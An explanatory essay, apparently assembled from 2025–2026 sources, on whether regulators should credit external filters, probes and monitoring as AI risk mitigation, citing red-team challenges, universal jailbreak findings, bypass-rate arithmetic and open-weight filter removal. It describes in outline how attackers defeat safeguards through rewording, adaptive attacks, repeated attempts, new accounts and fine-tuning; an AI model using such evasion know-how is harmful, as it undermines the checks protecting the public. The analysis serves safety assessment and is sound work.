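# Should regulators count add-on filters as risk mitigation when they assess AI models?

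## What an external filter does and what it means to credit one

An external filter is software that sits outside an AI model and checks what users send to the model, what the model sends back, or both. If it finds something the operator has forbidden, it blocks the text, alters it or flags it for review. It does not change the model itself. Engineers also call external filters guardrails, safety classifiers or bolt-on filters, and most commercial chatbots now use several.

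Regulators have to care about filters because developers cite them as a reason to release models with dangerous abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could find unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. That put Astra at the highest danger level in the company's own rules. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company still judged the model fit for release because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Those safeguards included training the model to refuse, along with filters and monitoring around it. To decide whether an outside assessor should accept that reasoning, it helps to first see what these safeguards do to a single request.

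### One harmful request, step by step

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to scale up production of a restricted chemical.

The message first meets an input filter. Simple input filters look for banned words. Better ones are language models, usually smaller than the model they guard, that score a message for one kind of harm. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built one. Anthropic wrote categories of permitted and forbidden content in ordinary English, had a language model generate examples of both, and trained the filter on the results. Explaining high-school chemistry was on the permitted list and scaling up restricted chemicals was on the forbidden one, so the filter should catch our request. It can miss the request if the user rewords it or breaks it into smaller questions that each look innocent.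 The company running the service controls this filter but may not have trained the model, since many firms build products on another company's model and add their own filters.

Careful filtering takes computing power, so operators often do it in two stages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that only checks whether a conversation touches on biology and chemistry or on cybersecurity. If it does, a slower "safety reasoner" sorts the content according to OpenAI's list of threats and blocks the high-risk cases. The weakness of this design is that the safety reasoner never examines conversations the fast classifier misses.

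If the message gets through, the model may still refuse it, because its developer trained it to. A jailbreak, meaning an input that gets a protected AI system to give help it should refuse, can defeat that training, and the model sometimes fails to refuse even without one. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that without filters, OpenAI's model occasionally included potentially hazardous material in its answers, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of viral mutations. If a model runs only on the developer's own machines, only the developer controls its refusal training. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its filters, hoping the two will not share blind spots.

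An output filter checks the model's answer as the model writes it. Models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, the output filter of Sharma and colleagues estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off once that estimate passes a set threshold. Later versions score the question and answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. The software around the filter can also fail. During Anthropic's tests, an implementation error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged the answer.

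When a filter blocks a request, the system can pass it to another model instead of simply refusing. For example, when the filters on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 block a request, a less capable Claude model answers it.

Finally, account monitoring looks for patterns across conversations that no single message would reveal. OpenAI sends accounts that cross its risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. It can then tighten the filters on the account, suspend it or ban it. By then, some of the harmful text may already have reached the user. When a business serves many people through OpenAI's programming interface, OpenAI can single out one misbehaving end user only if the business attaches an identifier to the traffic, which the system card describes as something customers *can* do. Monitoring can also flag the wrong person, and OpenAI's help page warns that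 feedback about a mistaken block does not immediately lift account-level checks.

### Safety inside the model

Of these four layers, only the model's own refusal is usually called model-level safety. This kind of safety lies in the weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training and that determine how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external safeguards that operate while the system is running.

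Developers can build safety into a model's weights in several ways. They can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, but the datasets are enormous, filtering them is expensive and error-prone, and whether a virology paper counts as harmful depends on who is reading it. They can also train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, often by attacking it with jailbreaks and teaching it to resist them. Or they can try to make it "unlearn" a subject, though *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that determined users can often bring the suppressed knowledge back.

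A safeguard inside the model can leave the underlying knowledge in place. A model trained to refuse a chemistry question may still contain the answer. Removing the training data aims to remove the knowledge itself, while refusal training changes only what the model does with it. Refusal training resembles a filter in this way, so an assessor who distrusts filters because the knowledge survives behind them should be somewhat suspicious of refusals too.

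Some safeguards straddle the line. While a model processes text it produces long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations, and a small classifier called a linear probe can read them. If *a* stands for the activations at some point in the text, the probe computes

p = σ(w·a + b)

where w and b are numbers learned from labelled examples and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The output p is an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. Since the model has to compute its activations anyway, the probe costs almost nothing to run. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, screen all traffic with such a probe, and pass suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines a probe with an ordinary external classifier. They found that the combination gave stronger protection than either part alone, apparently because the probe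 picks up signals that the external classifier misses.

GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, the two more capable models in that family, have something similar. If their activations suggest a harmful answer may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check determines whether to block it or let it continue. OpenAI has to train new classifiers for each model because activation patterns differ between models. Still, in a risk assessment, a probe belongs with the external filters because it doesn't change the weights and the operator can switch it off.

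### What it means to give credit

Credit is the reduction in assessed risk that an assessor, such as a regulator, accepts because a safeguard is present. Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. As Ziosi and colleagues note, risk-management standards expect companies to reassess risk after adding safeguards, so giving some credit is a normal part of the process. Deciding how much to give is difficult.

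In a hypothetical case, a developer switches off the safeguards on its new model and tests this unmitigated version with 100 harmful biology requests. The model answers all 100 in useful detail, and the assessor rates it high risk. The developer then adds a filter, repeats the test and reports that the filter blocks 95 requests. The bypass rate, the share of harmful requests in a stated test that get past the safeguard, is therefore 5%. The assessor now rates the system low risk and approves it, although the model itself has not changed. The drop from high to low is the credit, and the low rating is the assessor's estimate of the residual risk. Both are based only on the 95% figure.

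What the figure means depends on the 100 requests. If the developer wrote them in plain English, the test measures how well the filter handles people who don't disguise their requests. In a real example with a similar figure, OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biology cases in a purpose-built test set, which mixed borderline examples from real traffic, conversations from its own investigators and synthetic examples. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, still found jailbreaks that worked across many cybersecurity requests on the same model family's safeguards. The two results don't contradict each other, because they concern different subjects and different kinds of test, but they show how little an assessor can learn from a single percentage about people who are trying to get around the filter.

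Attackers can also try repeatedly. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of slipping through, someone who tried 14 times would have a better than even chance of at least one success, and someone who tried 45 times would have about a 90% chance. Real attempts are not independent, which can make the true chance higher or lower. OpenAI argues that a would-be bioweapon maker needs tailored help over many steps, so frequent blocks and bans would hinder them even if an occasional answer leaked. That is reasonable if the leaks are scattered, but it fails against a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests, because an attacker who has found one can reuse it at every step. Sharma and colleagues say that such a jailbreak effectively turns the model into a version without safeguards. Our assessor's 5% figure doesn't distinguish between five scattered misses and one trick that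 works every time.

The filter also has to stay on. Operators adjust filters all the time, often for good reasons. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and released Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model, to a small group of trusted partners with fewer safeguards. OpenAI gives vetted biologists and security researchers looser settings, though it keeps monitoring them and still blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. Anthropic warns that the behaviour of its cybersecurity filters might change over time. An assessor who approves a model because of its filter has therefore approved only one configuration of it on one date. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so the user decides whether it has a filter at all.

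### The price of a low bypass rate

A developer can also raise the 95% figure without improving the filter. Most of these filters produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which a request is blocked. Lowering the threshold blocks more harmful requests, but it also raises the false-positive rate (the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks).

A hypothetical service receives a million requests a day, of which 200 are harmful. With a high threshold, its filter stops 160 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 500 harmless ones, giving a bypass rate of 20% and a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. When the operator lowers the threshold, the same filter stops 190 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 10,000 harmless ones. The bypass rate falls to 5%, but the false-positive rate rises to about 1%, with more than 300 additional mistaken blocks for each extra harmful request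 stopped. A developer could truthfully report either bypass rate, and could even reach a rate of zero with a filter that blocked everything.

To deal with this trade-off, Cunningham and colleagues fixed the refusal rate in several of their tests. They set the threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations, then measured how well it withstood attack. This makes different filters easier to compare. With Fable 5, Anthropic put more weight on catching dangerous requests. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that the filter blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get past. At launch, the margin in biology was so wide that Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question.

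Such a setting need not be permanent. Anthropic reports in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it rewrote the filter's rules, retrained the filter and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. It says the new version still generally fires on harmful and dual-use research questions. If so, the filter became better at telling those questions apart from benign ones, which changing the threshold alone would not achieve. An assessor looking only at the drop in blocks could not tell whether the filter had improved or only its threshold had changed.

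The false-positive rate also depends on what the company meant to block. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use, and benign. Penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's systems with permission, is high-risk dual use, and Fable 5's filters are meant to block it. Anthropic's documentation for the later Fable 5.1 defines false positives as uses the classifier is not intended to block. By that definition, refusing an honest penetration tester is not a false positive.

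### Why developers like filters, and the basic worry

The practical case for filters is strong. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski note that a company can add filters without retraining the model, update them on a separate schedule, and use one set for many purposes. All three work for Luminos.AI, an AI governance vendor. They have little reason to exaggerate these benefits, because they go on to argue that companies rely on filters far too heavily.

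Perhaps the biggest advantage of an external filter is that developers can build one quickly. In June 2026 the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards. Anthropic had a new classifier ready within about two weeks, and says it blocks that technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more innocent coding and debugging work. Filters also use computing power. The early system of Sharma and colleagues added 23.7% to the computing needed for each answer, and later designs add far less. Adding a filter is still a small undertaking compared with retraining a large model.

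Filters also leave the model's useful abilities intact. Removing virology from the training data denies it to vaccine researchers as well as the public, whereas a filter can block the public and let a vetted laboratory through. A filter also lets a developer block one subject and release the rest of the model. Anthropic says it used a very broad biology filter on Fable 5 because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months.

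The basic worry about filters comes from the same fact, because a model that keeps its useful ability also keeps the dangerous one. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic acknowledged that without safeguards people could misuse the model's abilities in areas such as cybersecurity. Anyone who finds a universal jailbreak, steals the weights or gets access through a badly configured service can use every ability the developer was worried about.

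A regulator could decide how much a filter lowers a model's assessed risk in at least three ways. It could give no credit, judging the unmitigated model and treating any filter as a bonus. It could give credit for having a filter, which makes the test roughly the question that Burt and colleagues put as "Do you have them?" Or it could give credit for measured performance, so that the size of the reduction depends on how well the filter does in a stated test, against stated attackers, in the configuration the public will use.

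## How often filters fail when they are tested

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed measurements that an assessor could use to decide how much credit filters deserve, starting with tests of the filters that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025. By mid-February 2025, the company had tested that design in three ways and got three results that are hard to reconcile at first sight.

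### The first Anthropic filters

In an automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without filters. Without filters, 86% of the prompts worked, so the model's own refusal training stopped only 14%. Adding filters cut the success rate to 4.4%, a reduction of about 95%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with filters. This difference of about 19 refusals was too small for Anthropic to rule out chance.

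Some of the 10,000 prompts were designed to get around classifiers, so this test was harder than one made up only of plain requests. But the list of prompts was fixed, so the test didn't cover people who change their approach after being blocked.

Anthropic had therefore also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype through HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws. Over two months, 183 of them took an active part. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent about 4,700 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400. Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six answered in similar detail to such a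 model.

This is a good result for the filter, with two large reservations. The prototype refused so many harmless requests that Anthropic doubted it was practical to deploy, so the test shows how well a filter can do when its operator mostly ignores false positives. The test also counted only jailbreaks that worked on all the questions. The software developer Simon Willison objected at the time that one that worked on only some would still have exposed a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that non-experts need reliable answers at nearly every step because they can't check the answers themselves. That seems right for a novice trying to build a weapon from nothing, but the argument is weaker for a trained chemist who is stuck on one step.

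In the last test, which ran for a week in February 2025, anyone could try to get a filtered Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Some 339 people tried, over more than 300,000 exchanges and roughly 3,700 hours. The filters held for five days, but in the last two days four people got answers to all eight questions. One used what Anthropic accepted as a universal jailbreak, and another used a borderline case. The company paid the four $55,000 in total.

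Anthropic points out that it had made the attackers' job easier than it would be in real life. An automatic grader told them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also didn't repair the filters during the week as weaknesses appeared. These points are fair, but a company seeking credit for its filters could still accurately cite the months in which nobody succeeded, and a critic could just as accurately cite the week in which somebody did.

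### The successor, and how much one success can prove

Anthropic's newer filters have a better record. Cunningham and colleagues judged them by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They compared four designs, the first of which is a version of the 2025 system:

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first design = 100) |
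|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter reading question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Probe first, then probe and filter combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The refusal column counts every blocked request, including any that were rightly blocked, so the final design mistakenly blocks at most 500 in every million requests. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this design adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model, compared with 23.7% for the original. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one high-risk vulnerability in the final design, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak.

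The rate at which testers found vulnerabilities fell by almost three quarters between the first row and the last, but the last row includes only one vulnerability. If the final design had been no better than the first, testers would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation treats the finds as independent, which is generous because testers share ideas and improve with practice. The filter probably did get better at stopping attacks, but the drop in cost is much better established.

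Test results also depend on who does the testing. No participant in Anthropic's reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design, so an assessor who read only the programme's results would have recorded none. However, Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Bypassing a filter may be less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because it can make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks, of a kind that could evade the older filters, affected Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions. The score fell from 74% to 32% with one attack and to 49% with the other. The researchers don't find this very reassuring, because the gap between the two suggests that someone could find an attack that harms the model's performance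 less.

### Why the developers' figures can't be ranked

The percentages that large developers were publishing by 2026 can't be meaningfully ranked because they measure different things. OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the biology cases in a set the company built. Anthropic's figure of more than 99% for the repaired Fable 5 filter covers one technique that Amazon researchers had found. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks in the company's own collection, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and presents this as progress in the model's training, separate from the filters added on top. Anthropic says that developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing how severe a jailbreak is.

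FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, tried to get around this by running the same attacks on four companies' products in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested 1,000 attacks they had assembled at random from a set of known components, and 500 that experts had assembled from the same set. They called an attack universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity.

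Universal attacks, which worked across at least one whole area, made up more than three quarters of the expert attacks on xAI's Grok 4.5 (385) and nearly half of those on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (231). Among the random attacks, 63 were universal against Grok and 18 against Gemini. The researchers estimated that an attacker using their tools would spend about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one for either model in this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

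Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, has cautioned against treating the results as a full assessment of Gemini's safety. He is right, and the same caution applies to models that did well. If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, an assessor can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks *of that kind* would work. FAR.AI also excluded any attack that adjusts itself in response to the target's answers. And because it tested finished products, with refusal training, filters and everything else in place, an assessor can't use its results to determine how much of the difference between Fable and Grok is due to filters.

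### What happens when the attacker can adapt

The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much excluding adaptive attacks matters. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it in any area, but the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing up to the launch. According to the security vendor Penligent, which summarised OpenAI's system card, UK AISI's testers developed some of these within hours, but with extensive "grey-box" access, which gave them some inside view of the system that ordinary users lack. Most criminals would have less access, but testing under these conditions is the most likely to reveal a weakness before somebody else finds it.

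*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar results from another independent test, in which researchers attacked Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with four families of automated methods and 7,826 harmful requests. A panel of three judge models checked each apparent success by majority vote. Both models resisted most of the attacks. According to the study's summary, disguises fixed in advance hardly worked, and most of the successes came from methods that kept revising the attack. A developer who tests only with a fixed list of prompts therefore misses the attacks most likely to succeed.

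UK AISI's testing record goes back to November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) states that its testers had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, so regulators can't rely on jailbreaks to make a model less capable.

Over the same period, the best systems got much harder to break. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness that made the first model answer biological misuse requests. The second model took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It credits the improvement to extra layers of protection, including better refusal training, real-time monitoring such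 as Anthropic's filters, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

That progress is concentrated in biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), by Xander Davies, who leads the institute's attack team, reports jailbreak times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Part of the reason is that a company may build a monitoring model that covers only one subject. UK AISI also found that systems answered some forbidden requests without any jailbreak. More capable models are not necessarily better protected. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks, and the amount of work the company had put into its defences mattered more.

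More recent results suggest that the gap between subjects may be narrowing, though the tests aren't directly comparable. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot that spring. But UK AISI announced in February 2026 that its researchers could automatically generate universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. If that becomes easy to copy, hours of expert time will be a poor measure of safety.

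A filter that takes seven hours to break would stop almost anyone acting on impulse and most people who lack the skill, but a competent and determined group could get through it in a working day. UK AISI itself claims only that safeguards delay the point at which a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, which gives society time to prepare. An assessor could credit a filter for that delay even if the institute breaks it every time, but not for removing the ability.

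### One small filter and 32 models

By contrast, the results for a filter tested at Peking University look almost too good to be true. In *A Blind Spot in Alignment*, Quan, Hao and colleagues (2026) wrote 631 requests to design toxic proteins and sent them to 32 models. They ran each answer through software that predicts whether a sequence looks like a real protein and whether it would be toxic. The share of answers that passed every check, and so counted as harmful, ranged from zero to 50.7% across the models, with a median of 11.4%. When they put a small input filter in front of the models, the share dropped to 0.5% or less for all 32.

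The filter is tiny by current standards, with 340 million weights. The team started with a language model already trained on a great deal of biomedical literature, then trained it further on 300 toxin requests and 300 harmless ones, none of which appeared in the test. The filter blocked 624 of the 631 toxin requests, a bypass rate of 1.1%, and wrongly blocked 3 of 300 harmless protein-design requests, a false-positive rate of 1%. Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter more than 20 times its size, wrongly blocked 11.3% of the same harmless requests and let through far more of the harmful ones. On this evidence, a specialised filter can perform better than a general one and use less compute.

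The experiment tested 32 models, but it tested the filter only once, on one set of 631 requests. Because the filter screened inputs, it blocked the same 624 requests for every model. No model gave more than three harmful answers to the remaining seven. Three out of 631 is 0.48%, which is the source of the "0.5% or less" figure. Three of the models had also scored zero before the filter was added. Software predicted the harm, since nobody made the proteins in a laboratory.

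The test did not include people trying to defeat the filter. The nearest thing to an attack was a check in which the researchers had a language model reword 50 of the requests in four different ways. The filter caught at least 96% of the requests with two of the rewordings, 92% with the third and 80% with the fourth. With only 50 requests, the true rate for the fourth could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. In a separate check, the researchers spread harmful requests over 90 scripted conversations, and the filter had flagged 97.8% of them by the third message.

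Automatic rewording by a program that never saw the filter's reactions raised the bypass rate from 1.1% to about 20%. A person who could see what the filter blocked and try again would presumably do better. Quan and colleagues acknowledge that filtering prompts can't fully solve the problem. Some of the seven missed requests show why, because they described real toxins that scientists also study as possible medicines, in language an honest researcher would use.

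A regulator could reasonably accept the 1.1% figure as evidence about careless users, but not about attackers. It also shouldn't compare the figure directly with UK AISI's results, which measure something different.

### What repetition does to a low bypass rate

The sums for the hypothetical filter with a 5% bypass rate rested on a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, whatever happened on the attempts before, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

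1 − (1 − p)^n

The bypass rate in Anthropic's automated test was 4.4%. At that rate, the chance of at least one success is 36% after 10 attempts and about 99% after 100. At the protein filter's bypass rate of 1.1%, the chance is 67% after 100 attempts. At 20%, the worst rate after rewording, it is 89% after 10 attempts.

An attacker may need many answers for an attack to be useful, but repeated attempts can still get them. If each attempt succeeds 4.4% of the time, an attacker who can try each of eight questions 100 times has about a 91% chance of getting all eight answered. That takes up to 800 attempts, which is not many for someone with a script, and the testers of Anthropic's final design made 198,000.

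These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but real attempts aren't. The 4.4% is an average over thousands of different prompts, and it's possible that a few of them work nearly every time and the rest never do. If so, an attacker gains nothing by resending a prompt that never works, however many times they try, but can reuse one that works and share it with others. The formula fits an attacker who draws a new prompt at random each time, which describes an automated search better than it describes a person.

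Attackers also learn as they go. In Anthropic's seven-day public challenge, four people cleared all eight questions, all of them in the last two days. If each success had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of all four falling in the last two would have been below 1%. This timing is what one would expect if attackers learned from each failure and *p* rose as a result, but it could also reflect the time needed to work through eight questions or the cash prize Anthropic announced on the third day.

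Models also vary from one run to the next, so an identical attack can succeed on the second or third try. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* reports that in an early round of UK AISI tests, testers ran the same attack patterns five times in a row on four models and got harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases. A developer who reports an attack's success rate on a single attempt has to say that the figure covers only one attempt.

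Account bans limit the number of attempts an attacker can make. If a company closes an account after five attempts, an attacker facing a 4.4% bypass rate has a 20% chance of at least one success, compared with 99% over 100 attempts. But an attacker who can open ten accounts gets 50 attempts, which raises the chance to 89%. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to return, which has to do with identity checks and payment details and little to do with the quality of the filter. An assessor who gives credit for bans should ask for evidence about returning users.

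Monitoring can lower *p* too. If staff notice a successful jailbreak and repair the filter, that jailbreak stops working for everyone. Anthropic deliberately left this out of its public challenge, so the results probably understate how well a monitored system would resist jailbreaks over months, though they don't show by how much.

A company with a strict ban policy also needs a filter with few false positives. An honest protein engineer who sends 100 requests a week through a filter with a 1% false-positive rate would get about one false alarm a week. If the company closed accounts after five alarms, it would ban the engineer in little more than a month. At a rate of 0.05%, the ban would take almost two years. Cutting false positives thus has a safety benefit, because it lets the company ban people sooner.

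### Refusal training fails too

These bypass rates mean little unless they are compared with the bypass rate of the usual alternative to a filter, which is training the model to refuse.

In Anthropic's automated test of 2025, the model failed to refuse 86% of the jailbreak prompts. In OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% and GPT-6 Astra 8.5%, which shows how much training can reduce the failure rate from one model to the next. OpenAI says it has also trained Astra to adjust its behaviour for users the company has flagged as potentially high risk.

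The protein study allows a closer comparison because Quan and colleagues tried the same 50 reworded requests on their filter and on several models without it. GPT-5 refused 97.5% of the full set of original requests, but after rewording, up to 52% of its responses were harmful, as were up to 58% of those from the smaller GPT-5-Mini. The researchers suspect that GPT-5-Mini had learned to react to words associated with toxins rather than to the biology. Claude Opus 4.6 gave no harmful response to any version.

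| Test | Refusal training: share that got past | Filter: share that got past |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 10,000 generated jailbreaks | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 86% | Same model with filters: 4.4% |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity jailbreaks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 41%; GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% | No matching figure |
| Quan and colleagues, 631 original requests | GPT-5: 2.5%; Claude Opus 4.6: 0% | Protein filter: 1.1% |
| Quan and colleagues, 50 reworded requests, worst result | GPT-5: at least 52%; Claude Opus 4.6: no harmful responses | Protein filter: 20% |

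GPT-5's 52% is a minimum because it includes only answers that the software judged harmful. The model may have tried to answer other requests but produced nonsense.

Only three of these rows compare a filter with refusal training. Anthropic's filters did far better than the model's own refusals, while the protein filter beat GPT-5 but did worse than Claude Opus 4.6 on both sets of requests. So neither filters nor refusal training is consistently more reliable. GPT-5 and the protein filter both did well on the original wording and worse on the new wording, but GPT-5's results dropped much more. If a regulator marks down filters because attackers can reword their requests, it has to mark down refusal training for the same reason, assessing each model separately.

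Quan and colleagues tested the Claude and GPT models through their developers' online services, where the developers may run filters of their own. Some of what looks like the effect of refusal training in the table could therefore come from filters that the researchers couldn't see. To separate the two, a developer has to run the same attacks on the model with its filters off and then with them on. Anthropic did that in early 2025, but with a fixed list of prompts and a model it has long since replaced.

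## Models released for download, where the filter can be left out

Everyone who attacked Anthropic's filters had to get past software running on Anthropic's machines. When a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be no filter to get past, because users run the model themselves and choose what to run with it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) consider filters worth releasing with open weights, but trivial for anyone who has the weights to disable (*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

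A small calculation shows what this does to a reported bypass rate. Let *b* be the filter's bypass rate, and let *q* be the share of harmful requests that people send to copies of the model with the filter running. If the model itself never refuses, the share of harmful requests that succeed is

1 − q(1 − b)

If 80% of harmful requests go to copies with the hypothetical filter, which has a 5% bypass rate, 24% of all harmful requests succeed. Even a perfect filter would only reduce that to 20%. The 80% is a high estimate, because people who want harmful answers have a reason to leave the filter out. For a hostile user, the filtered share *q* can be zero, and then the bypass rate *b* has no effect on the result. An assessor who lowers the model's risk rating because of the 5% figure has assessed the filtered version, which this user doesn't have to use.

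### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

In August 2022, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. The accompanying code included a "safety checker", which examined each finished image before the user saw it. The developers didn't document the checker, so Rando, Paleka and colleagues used the code to work out how it operated (*Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, 2022).

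The checker passed each image to CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns images and captions into long lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. It compared the image's list, x, with 17 stored lists, each standing for a forbidden concept, and blacked out the image if for any concept *i*

cos(x, cᵢ) > tᵢ

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two lists point in nearly the same direction, and tᵢ is the threshold for that concept. The checker also had three "special care" concepts. If an image came close to one of them, the checker lowered its other thresholds and blocked more images.

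The developers had published the numbers but not the words they represented. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 concepts exactly and found near matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity. The special-care concepts described children, but the checker let through violent pictures of children because nothing on the main list covered violence. It also blocked 8 of 15 attempts at a harmless picture of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced Trump with Joe Biden.

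The developers said they had hidden the words to spare users explicit material. That's understandable, but it meant that a business building on the model couldn't learn from any documentation that the checker ignored gore. A regulator who gave credit simply for having a filter would still have counted this one as risk mitigation.

A better list would not have fixed the larger problem, which was that anyone running the code could omit the checker, because it ran as a separate step after the model had made the image. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. People often made those versions by training the model further, so omitting the checker is only part of the explanation. In 2022, Rando and colleagues thought that choosing the training images carefully would probably prevent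 far more misuse than any output filter.

### Optional filters for language models

Developers of open-weight language models now offer much more capable filters, but users are free to leave them out. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard to accompany its Qwen models, IBM has Granite Guardian and Nvidia has NemoGuard.

These filters help people who want them, such as a school setting up a chatbot for its pupils. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the filters prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers a starting point for their own protections. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, produced the framework jointly with Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. Z.AI has an interest in getting credit for such filters, yet its staff agree that anyone with the weights can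 disable them.

The deterrence claim looks weak. Tse and colleagues themselves point out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, after which an unskilled user only has to download it. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

That should also stop an assessor from simply moving the credit from filters to refusal training. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further, changes the model's weights and can undo refusals. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences added after a model's main training withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning when outside teams test them. Even fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can weaken refusals. Safeguards built into an open-weight model's weights therefore deserve credit only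 to the extent that they survive fine-tuning.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Removing dangerous material from the training data seems the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model is released, because the model never learns what an attacker would want to recover. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on language models with 6.9 billion weights that they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

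The researchers tried to keep the training data free of biology used as a fairly harmless stand-in for bioweapons knowledge, including dual-use virology and the genetic engineering of viruses. Their strict filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a technical list, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the final phase and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on one format of the biology test.

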